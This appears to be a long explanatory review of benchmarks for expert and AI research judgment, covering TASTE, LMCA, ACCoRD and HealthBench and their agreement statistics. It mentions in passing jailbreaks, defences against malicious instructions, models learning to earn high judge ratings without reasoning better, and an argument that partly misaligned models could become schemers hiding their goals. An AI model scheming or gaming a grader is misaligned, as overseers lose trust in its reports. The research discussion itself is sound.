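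In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had experts rescore business proposals after a longer gap of about three months. The experts gave the same score in 37.5 percent of cases, a score one point higher in 37.5 percent and one point lower in 25 percent. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but these percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight. The changes went in both directions, which fits the Duke evidence of individual inconsistency better than it fits a drift shared by all the experts.

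Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small language model reproduce each of nine experts' exact scores. After they edited the model using a few examples and the expert's background, it was right 27.9 percent of the time, up from 17.9 percent. That accuracy is less poor than it looks if the experts matched their own earlier scores only 37.5 percent of the time. However, a model can sometimes beat 37.5 percent by always predicting an expert's most common score, so that figure isn't a strict limit.

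Adding the experts' written criteria reduced the model's accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or that they rationalised their scores afterwards, since they wrote the criteria after scoring. The small model may also have been bad at applying the criteria. At Duke, by contrast, scientists' overall scores fitted well with a calculation that combined their own dimension scores with the weights they said they gave each dimension. This is weak evidence that the stated weights were accurate, because a scientist who likes an idea will probably score it well on most dimensions, so almost any set of weights would have fitted.

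## Safety researchers comparing research proposals in the TASTE benchmark

The scientists at Duke worked alone when they rated ideas, and many changed their scores when they saw the same idea again. Judges might do better if they could talk to each other, because a colleague can point out a misread sentence or an earlier paper. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss them in pairs and then revise their scores. The clearest resulting preferences became a benchmark of 92 questions, each about which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

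AI safety researchers look for ways to prevent harm from AI systems. Some developers hope to automate much of this work, which would require models that can recognise which projects are worth doing. Experiments can't always show which ones are, partly because some of the research concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet.

### Building the benchmark

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question might have led to each proposal, and added some questions of their own. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well in tests but fail against new attacks in real use. For each of the final 45 questions, the model wrote 80 proposals. Automated filtering, with some human feedback, cut these to three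 per question, or 135 in all.

The filtering favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality but reduced novelty, so the benchmark may be a poor test of how well a judge recognises unfamiliar kinds of good ideas.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years' experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four judges for each question. They first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four judges for each question then split into two pairs. Partners discussed their disagreements, then each revised their own scores without having to agree. Judges were scheduled to spend about six minutes on each proposal alone and four discussing it.

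With two pairs, Baig and colleagues could compare a researcher's preferences with those of people who hadn't heard the same conversation. The labelling researcher is the one whose preference they were checking, and the held-out researchers are the two in the other pair.

### Whether discussion brought the researchers closer

The table shows how often held-out researchers preferred the same proposal as the labelling researcher when both pairs had judged the same question. It leaves out ties, so guessing would give 50 percent.

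| Labelling researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Researchers working alone agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion didn't raise agreement overall. The paper's headline figure of 68 percent agreement applies only to judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, and corresponds to a kappa of 0.36. It comes from 58 comparisons, so a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 80 percent. The true uncertainty is larger because several comparisons can come from the same question.

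Discussion may have improved the confidence ratings more than the scores. A researcher who learns that their partner read a proposal quite differently might lower their confidence from strong to medium. If discussion changed only the confidence ratings, overall agreement would stay the same, but agreement would rise in the strong group and fall in the others. The table roughly fits that pattern. Partners may also have moved closer to each other without moving closer to the other pair, as reviewers on the two NeurIPS committees seem to have done.

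Baig and colleagues argue that discussion helps more than a second opinion alone. They took the judgments that researchers had made with strong confidence before discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. The averaged scores agreed with held-out researchers 57 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion. But the two figures cover different sets of judgments, because confidence was rated before discussion in one and after it in the other. The gap could therefore come from better scores or from better confidence ratings. Chance could also explain a difference of 11 points in samples this small.

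The best evidence that discussion helps comes from cases in which a strongly confident researcher scored two proposals at least 2 points apart. Held-out researchers agreed with 46 percent of these preferences before discussion and 83 percent after it. A rise this large is unlikely to be luck, but it is based on only 26 comparisons before discussion and 18 after, and it is the largest of several changes the paper reports.

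### What the filters keep

Four researchers comparing three proposals on each of 45 questions could produce 540 preferences. Only 19 had both strong confidence after discussion and a score gap of at least 2 points. To get more, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions, since researchers had scored them all on the same scale, and this added 147 pairs. Four proposals dominated the total, one appearing in 40 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, 18 of them between proposals written for the same question.

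Pairs from different questions are harder to check because often no single held-out researcher had scored both proposals. For these pairs, Baig and colleagues randomly drew one held-out researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two scores.

Suppose the labelling researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. The held-out researchers for A gave it a 3 and a 4, and those for B gave it a 4 and a 2. There are four ways to draw one held-out score for each proposal. Two put A ahead, one puts B ahead and one is a tie. If we leave out the tie, two of the three remaining draws agree with the labelling researcher.

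Agreement across the whole benchmark was 77 percent, which the paper uses as its estimate of expert accuracy. This is probably a little low, because a strict researcher may have scored one proposal in a pair and a lenient researcher the other. Baig and colleagues also report a more common measure, which counts only the pairs where a single held-out researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77 percent estimate also depends on which pairs the limit on appearances removed. Removing them at random gave figures from 70 to 82 percent.

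Neither estimate is the human ceiling, because the held-out researchers make mistakes too. If each researcher had an independent 87 percent chance of picking the proposal most experts would prefer, two researchers would agree 77 percent of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), but a judge who always picked that proposal would match 87 percent of the labels.

The filters make the labels more reliable mainly by removing the difficult choices. The benchmark can test whether a model recognises a difference that seemed large to a confident researcher, but it can't test whether the model would choose well between two good proposals, which a funder has to do after rejecting the weak ones. The 77 percent figure also doesn't describe how well researchers judge proposals in general, since their agreement across all the comparisons in the table was close to 50 percent.

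The filters also narrow the range of people whose taste the benchmark measures. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, including 38 from one person, and four supplied none. Researchers who often felt strongly confident had more influence, whether or not their confidence was justified.

In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without filtering the judgments by discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. The even split is therefore weak evidence that the AI proposals were as good as the human ones, since researchers who couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones would have produced the same split whichever kind was better.

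### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause, so the shares are approximate. The last column lists what might settle each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading it together |
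| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Hearing about it from the partner |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| They expected different results | 23% | An experiment |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | A decision about priorities |
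| Other | 19% | – |

The first two causes, which account for 26 percent of the disagreements, are mistakes or gaps in knowledge that a partner can correct. Different expectations and priorities account for 44 percent. Researchers can discover these differences by talking, but the conversation gives neither of them a reason to think the other is right.

Expectations can be wrong, however. If two researchers disagree about whether a training technique will work on a new kind of task, someone can try it, as the Stanford researchers did with ideas about prompting. Expectations about how future AI systems will behave can't be tested until those systems exist. No experiment can show how much weight to give novelty relative to feasibility.

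One pair of researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to break its safety rules, leave detectable traces in its behaviour. One considered it a simple and necessary first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty. After they discussed it, the first researcher gave it the same score as the partner's favourite, but both still ranked their original choice first.

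Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals closer to their own specialities, so that their expectations are better informed. This could improve the judgments, but it could also raise agreement without improving them, because specialists who chose to spend their careers on a technique may all expect it to work.

### Discussion in Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Amabile kept judges apart so that one persuasive judge couldn't sway the others into agreement. Researchers who collect expert forecasts have often let experts learn from one another, under rules that limit this risk. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, receive a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. They don't know who gave which answer, so an expert's fame has less influence on the others.

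The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", allows more conversation. Experts make private estimates, see how the others answered and discuss the differences. They then make new private estimates, which the organiser averages.

Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to IDEA. Both collect private judgments before and after the discussion. But each label in TASTE comes from one person's revised scores, whereas IDEA averages the whole group's. Partners in TASTE also knew whose opinion they were hearing, so one could have given in to the other's confidence or reputation.

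TASTE has a good safeguard against that problem. Baig and colleagues compare each researcher only with people in the other pair, so agreement between partners doesn't count. If one partner talks the other into a strange opinion, the other pair will probably disagree with it. The safeguard is weaker against opinions that both pairs held from the start. All ten researchers came through either MATS, a research fellowship, or Constellation, an AI safety research centre, much as the poets who judged the SciFaiku came through one workshop.

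Whether judges should talk to each other depends on what their scores are for. Amabile wanted to know whether people recognise creativity independently, and discussion would have spoiled the evidence. A laboratory choosing its next project has less reason to keep judges apart, because discussion can correct a misreading. Recording each judge's scores before any discussion serves both purposes. TASTE did this, so it can show that overall agreement didn't rise after discussion.

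Delphi and IDEA have another advantage when experts estimate something measurable, such as next year's sales, because an organiser can later check whether the revised answers were more accurate than the original ones. With TASTE, an organiser can check only whether the revised answers agree more with each other.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. They gave each model two proposals and the instructions the researchers had received, and asked it to estimate the probability that the labelling researcher had scored one proposal higher than the other. They averaged each model's estimates over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the original questions.

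Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60 percent of the labels, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59 percent and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41 percent. These scores look very much like the results of guessing. If 19 people each answered 92 questions by tossing a coin, their scores would average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and would typically range from about 40 to 60 percent. The models' scores averaged 52 percent with a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

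The evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is somewhat better. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it spent more effort on reasoning. When it could see the original questions, it matched 69 percent of the labels on the 74 pairs drawn from different questions. A guesser would do that well only about one time in a thousand. But with 19 models and several ways to divide the pairs, some impressive results will occur by luck.

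Small changes to the task also changed scores a lot. Claude Opus 5 matched 51 percent of the labels when asked to predict the researcher's choice and 62 percent when asked for its own opinion. Fable 5 scored 46 percent without the researchers' instructions.

Newer models didn't clearly do better than older ones. The three GPT-5.6 models that Baig and colleagues tested, released in July 2026, each matched 48 percent of the labels, while Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, matched 56 percent. A score below 50 percent could mean that a model consistently picks proposals for a quality the researchers don't value, in which case reversing its answers would raise its score. It could also be chance, since random guessing on 92 pairs would score 45 percent or less about one time in six.

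The models gave the research question too much weight when both proposals answered the same one. Their instructions, which the researchers also received, said that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should judge the content instead. The models based 42 percent of their explanations for those pairs on the question, compared with 5 percent for pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs, from about 29 to 47 percent. This removed the bias, but the models still showed no skill at judging these pairs, because 47 percent is no better than guessing.

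The order of the proposals also mattered. Swapping two proposals changed the probability Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max assigned to each by an average of 25 percentage points, the largest shift of any model. But asking it again in the same order changed the probability by 16 points, so ordinary inconsistency accounted for much of the shift. For Fable 5, both figures were about 4 points.

Some models made useful judgments of novelty but didn't use them when choosing between proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the models' answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences but were almost unrelated to the models' own preferences. Those preferences mostly followed the models' judgments of importance, which were only weakly related to the researchers' labels.

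The gap between the headline figures, 60 percent for models and 77 percent for people, is also less certain than it appears. On the 52 pairs that include none of the four most common proposals, the human estimate falls to about 70 percent and Fable 5 scores 62 percent. The researchers had also talked to a partner before giving their final scores, while each model worked alone. Before those discussions, the researchers predicted one another's judgments no better than chance.

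### Errors that experts share

Even perfect agreement between the two pairs wouldn't show that they were right, because reviewers share assumptions and methods and can all miss the same error. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raised this problem three months before TASTE appeared. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), argues that human judgment is systematically flawed on some of the most important tasks in safety research.

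Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether as a historical example of experts agreeing on something false. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that this substance carried light waves. A panel of them would have agreed with one another, and probably just as well with a held-out panel. Experiments, and later Einstein's theory of special relativity, changed physicists' minds. Bowkis and colleagues worry that safety research may not be corrected in time, because the experiment that exposes an error might be the release of a dangerous system.

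They expect the Delphi method and similar forms of structured discussion to be insufficient. A partner can catch a misreading only by reading the passage differently. If everyone in the field makes the same mistaken assumption, discussion may simply make them more confident in it. Training adds a further problem, because a model that learns from experts' approval will stop making the errors they notice and keep making the ones they miss.

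Baig and colleagues cite this paper but don't answer the objection directly. They defend predicting experts' preferences as a proxy for one part of research judgment. A model that predicted those preferences well could stand in for researchers' feedback and speed up their work. This defence is reasonable if the alternative is to ask the same researchers, since the model would repeat errors they would have made anyway.

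The defence is weaker if developers use the benchmark to find or train a model with better judgment than the researchers. Suppose the researchers all misjudge the same 20 of 100 pairs. A model that copies them will score 100 percent and a model that is always right will score 80 percent, so a developer who trusts the scores will choose the less accurate model.

Experimental results can help expose a shared mistake. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research and development. The model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. The score depends on what the experiments achieve, so no expert has to approve of the plan. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human baseline, which was the best human attempt on each problem, and reached the same level with less than half the experimental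 computing.

This doesn't contradict the results from TASTE, because Baig and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5. But it means a low score on TASTE is weak evidence that a model lacks every kind of research judgment. Sherburn gave the models and the experts a problem and a measure of success. The researchers in TASTE also had to consider whether a problem was worth solving, and some of their most persistent disagreements were about that.

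## Rating arguments instead of conclusions in the LMCA dataset

Two safety researchers who disagree about a whole proposal may still agree that a particular objection to it is sound. Philosophers are often in this position. They have argued about free will for centuries without settling it, yet both sides accept that many of the same arguments are important. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models by having experts rate objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, then testing whether models gave similar ratings.

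They call the questions behind these debates conceptual. No one can realistically find out the answer to a conceptual question, and there is no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can make progress on it by debating arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer isn't a conceptual question, because scientists can investigate it with experiments.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob objects that the theory fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice hasn't considered such cases, but nearly irrelevant if she has already limited her theory to finite ones. Alice and Bob could agree on both points and still disagree about utilitarianism as much as before.

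### Seven ratings for one objection

Each item in the dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs a position text with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. They follow a long rubric, unlike Amabile's judges, who got no criteria.

One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". According to another, the second premise does, because if all of Dahlia's moral beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do.

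The table gives the ratings by Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen, in that order, and those by Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, for the first critique.

| Scale | What it measures | "Ought" in first premise | Opus 4's rating | "Ought" in second premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on what the critique attacks | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes what it attacks | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
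| Correctness | What share of its claims are true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the criticism | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

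Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, but the experts gave them nearly opposite overall ratings. The first critique confuses reporting a belief with sharing it. Someone can accept that Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline without thinking that he ought to. Opus 4 made the same mistake and praised the critique for finding a hidden "ought".

Strength and centrality are hard to rate separately. Suppose a critique shows that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, fails some unimportant test of a voting system. One expert might take the critique's target to be approval voting itself, and rate the critique 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another might take the target to be the narrow claim that approval voting passes the test, and rate the critique 0.1 for centrality and 1 for strength. Multiplying the two ratings gives 0.1 either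 way, which is roughly the share of the position that the critique refutes. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the products. To reach an overall rating, the expert starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors.

### Fifty-two critiques and eight hours of discussion

To test how well experts agree, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. At first, the raters did not see each other's ratings. They then discussed their differences in writing and in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and revised their ratings. They were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, not merely because others disagreed.

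The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average. The error in the overall rating has half the weight in this distance, and the combined errors on the other scales have the other half. Identical ratings have a distance of 0. By the same measure, Opus 4's ratings of the first Aunt Dahlia critique were 0.73 away from Cooper's.

| Ratings | Distance, all 52 critiques | Distance, the 23 critiques everyone rated |
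|---|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Across all 52 critiques, every expert's first ratings were closer to the final average than those of GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper. On the smaller set, the expert furthest from the average was about as far from it as GPT-5.

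The comparison favours the experts somewhat, because the average includes their own final ratings. With four raters, a person's distance from the average of the other three is a third larger than their distance from the average of all four. Even if increased by a third, the experts' final distances would stay below 0.1.

Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Many had come from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Three large disagreements remained, including one in which the raters still found each other's interpretations of the text implausible.

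Another critique concerned the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three experts gave this critique 0.70 or more, while Cooper gave it 0.35. They disagreed about how intuitive the comparison was, and people's intuitions about such cases are often close to their views on the original question.

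The last disagreement was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Under the rubric, raters should give little credit for a point so obvious that the position's author must already have considered it. The experts disagreed about whether anyone making this proposal would already have considered the objection, so their ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

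### Whether arguments are easier to judge than conclusions

The experts agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. This is the best direct evidence for the idea behind LMCA, but only a single case. Cooper and colleagues also found that differences in interpretation caused much more disagreement than differences over conclusions.

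The raters didn't score the conclusions in the same way, so the test can't show how much easier arguments are to judge. A fuller test would have the same people rate both how likely each position is to be true and how good each critique is. If arguments are easier to judge, the raters should agree much more closely about the critiques than about the positions.

The range of quality may also explain some of the agreement. The average overall rating in the dataset is only a little above 0.3, and many of the critiques written by models are very weak. Cooper and colleagues found strength harder to rate objectively between about 0.2 and 0.8 than near either end of the scale. Hodgson's wine judges were also more consistent about wines they disliked.

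Good ratings of individual arguments also don't settle the original question. A judge could rate every objection to utilitarianism perfectly without knowing how to weigh them together.

### Why a perfect judge would score about 85

The 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques (now called arguments) of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

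According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100.

A perfect judge wouldn't reproduce the experts' random errors, so it would score less than 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that it would score about 85, which is the human ceiling for this dataset. A ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.72 for the labels, by the square-root rule.

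More ratings would raise the ceiling. With twice as many independent ratings per argument, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.84 and a ceiling of about 92. A typical expert would score below the ceiling. If the labels all came from one person and another expert were equally reliable, that expert would score about 72 (0.85 × 0.85). A model that scored 80 would then predict the labels better than the second expert, but less well than a perfect judge.

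As in TASTE, a judge loses points for being right where all the experts are wrong. Such a judge might score well below 85, and a model that scores 90 has probably learned the raters' peculiarities.

LMCA makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench, make up 20 percent each. ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions are logically consistent. DTBench has 407 scored questions about decisions in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as its copies, will do. Epoch AI describes these questions as having objectively correct answers. A perfect model could score 100 on ACCoRD and DTBench but only about 85 on LMCA, so the index's ceiling is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

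In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the DTBench questions correctly, so most of the room for improvement was in the other two tests.

### One main rater and her colleagues

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. The dataset has only 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 arguments have just one. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how well it predicts Cooper's ratings.

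Cooper and colleagues rely mainly on critiques that others also rated to show that Cooper's ratings aren't just personal taste. The table shows how far each colleague's ratings and GPT-5's ratings of the same critiques were from Cooper's first ratings.

| Colleague | Critiques | Colleague's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
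| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three colleagues came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did, so they clearly shared much of her standard. But Cooper's first ratings in the validation test were 0.123 from the final average, near the high end of the experts' range. She had made many of them under earlier versions of the rubric. Cooper has since rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the best model judges. This should correct some mistakes, but it would miss any that she shares with the models, and it could make the models look slightly better than they are.

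The colleagues also have much in common. The four main raters all work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and have written the dataset's papers together. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets of argument ratings, found that they often include little information about the raters, and that the raters lacked social and demographic diversity. LMCA at least names its raters, so readers can judge what outlook the raters might share.

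That outlook could matter most when a critique relies on a disputed theory. One position is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of this position relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it harms a particular person. The child would not otherwise have existed, so on this view nobody is worse off. Philosophers have developed strong arguments against that view, though many people find it appealing at first. Cooper and colleagues didn't always agree on how much those arguments should count against the critique, and philosophers who defend the view might rate the critique higher than any of them did. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters could have produced different results.

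The experts may also have persuaded each other during their long discussion without getting closer to the truth. The TASTE researchers could check for this by comparing each pair with people who hadn't heard its conversation, but everyone in the LMCA test joined the same discussion. However, Cooper and colleagues kept the original blind ratings, so the agreement in the table above doesn't depend on the discussion.

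Cooper rechecked most of her ratings for the 52 critiques before seeing the others' ratings. Her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the distances that experts reached after discussion. Social pressure can't explain that change, although Cooper may later have moved the average toward her ratings by persuading the others. She also had model judges' assessments, but found them much less useful than checking her work.

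### Training a judge on the ratings

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to predict the experts' ratings. The model had to answer with a digit from 0 to 9 for each critique, without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers used the average of the digits as its rating, weighting each digit by the probability the model gave it. If the model gave 7 a probability of 60 percent and 8 a probability of 40 percent, its rating was 7.4.

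Training rewarded the model for putting most of its probability near the expert's rating. If training had scored only the model's average rating, the model could have matched a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

The researchers then tested the model on pairs of critiques it hadn't trained on, where both critiques attacked the same position. If a judge puts a pair in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the experts' ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.95 and 0.05 is an error of 0.9, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 is an error of only 0.02. In the 2025 paper, the average error was 0.173 for random guessing and 0.080 for GPT-5.

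The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five ways, and training reduced the error each time. It closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. In one division, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 in a run of twelve passes.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model gave 29 percent of the model-written critiques and 10 percent of the human-written ones a rating of at least 0.9. After training, it rated none of them that high.

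The trained model might have learned only to mark down writing that sounds like AI. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, so a judge could do well by guessing who wrote each one. To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the trained model kept its advantage over the original model. The advantage therefore doesn't come from memorised wording, but it could still come from a cue that survives rewording, such as vagueness.

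The test also can't show whether the model learned to judge arguments or learned Cooper's habits, because her ratings dominate both the training data and the test data. Testing the model against experts whose ratings weren't in its training data would help distinguish the two. The researchers also expect a problem if developers use such a judge to train other models, because those models may learn to get high ratings without reasoning any better.

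Cooper and colleagues want AIs to get better at conceptual reasoning because much of the work of reducing AI risk depends on it. williawa (2026) objects to this goal in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, arguing that current AIs are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning, and that this weakness keeps partly misaligned models from becoming schemers, which pursue their own goals while hiding them. If so, a judge good enough to train on could do more harm than good, although developers could still use it to measure what models can do.

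### Checking a model's opinions against each other

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) asks separate copies of the same model related questions and checks whether the answers are consistent. It doesn't compare the model with people, so it avoids the problem of choosing raters. Suppose one copy gives a 20 percent probability that a certain chatbot is conscious, and another gives a 30 percent probability that it is conscious and can suffer. The answers can't both be right, because every case in which the chatbot is conscious and can suffer is also a case in which it is conscious.

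Betting shows what is wrong with these answers. If the model bought and sold bets at its stated probabilities, and someone could eventually learn the truth, a trader could profit with certainty. The trader would sell the model a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if the chatbot is conscious and can suffer, and buy from it a 20-cent ticket that pays $1 if the chatbot is conscious. The trader would start 10 cents ahead. Whenever the trader owed $1 on the first ticket, the model would owe $1 on the second, so the model would always lose at least 10 cents.

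A theorem by Bruno de Finetti extends this to any number of questions. A set of probabilities avoids certain loss exactly when it fits some consistent assignment of probabilities to all the possibilities. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses the theorem to test language models, since a computer can check a set of answers without knowing which events occur.

Inconsistency can also be a sign of factual error. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested how consistently seven leading models followed the law of total probability. Under this law, the overall chance of rain must equal the average of the chances on cloudy and clear days, weighted by how likely each kind of day is. The most consistent model was about 4.5 times as consistent as the least, and when a model was persistently inconsistent on a question, its answer was more likely to be wrong.

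Passing such a test is weaker evidence, since consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, a model could pass the chatbot test by answering 50 percent to both questions. A constraint that the probabilities of three mutually exclusive possibilities total no more than 100 percent would detect this, because three answers of 50 percent add up to 150 percent. ACCoRD uses 18 types of constraint on probabilities and preferences.

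People still have to check that the constraints are sound, since a badly worded one could penalise a model for a contradiction that isn't there. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints for ACCoRD and an automated system screened them, but the index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues also checked and approved.

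## Physicians writing criteria for medical advice in HealthBench

A model can pass every consistency test and still recommend the wrong medicine for a sick child. Spotting that mistake takes medical knowledge, but physicians can't read every reply a chatbot writes. For HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should contain. A model judge can then apply those criteria to replies the physicians never see.

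According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on HealthBench, which has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each conversation ends with a message from a user, and the model under test writes the next reply. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, about ten on average, whereas LMCA's raters use one rubric for every argument.

### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive criteria describe what a reply should include, and negative ones describe errors. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the conversation and the reply, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score for the conversation is:

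score = points earned / sum of all positive points

Suppose a parent writes that a three-year-old has had a cold for four days and asks whether to give her leftover antibiotics. The chatbot replies that antibiotics don't work on colds, lists the signs that call for urgent care, and suggests half a dose of the parent's own cold medicine to help the child sleep. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes the first criterion below from HealthBench. The others are invented.

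| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Lists signs that the child needs urgent care | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Asks whether the child has a fever | 5 | No | 0 |
| Suggests giving the child an adult's cold medicine | −9 | Yes | −9 |

The reply earns 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 percent. If the model judge overlooked the cold medicine, the score would be 75 percent.

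The physician also judges how many points each criterion is worth. A second reply that says only that antibiotics don't treat viruses would score 35 percent, more than the first. If the physician had made the cold medicine worth −5 instead of −9, the first reply would score 50 percent, more than the second.

The judge scores a reply only against the listed criteria, so it also can't reward a useful suggestion or penalise a dangerous one that the physician didn't anticipate.

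### Criteria from one physician and from several

Most of the criteria are specific to one conversation and may reflect only one physician's opinion. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, such as whether a reply is free of factual errors. AiNews reports that a consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if most of the physicians who considered it agreed it was appropriate. At least one consensus criterion applies to 3,671 of the conversations.

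Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. On accuracy and completeness, the overviews met 91 percent of the consensus criteria but only 43 percent of the specific ones. Consensus criteria are easier to meet because criteria that several physicians accept for many conversations tend to be general.

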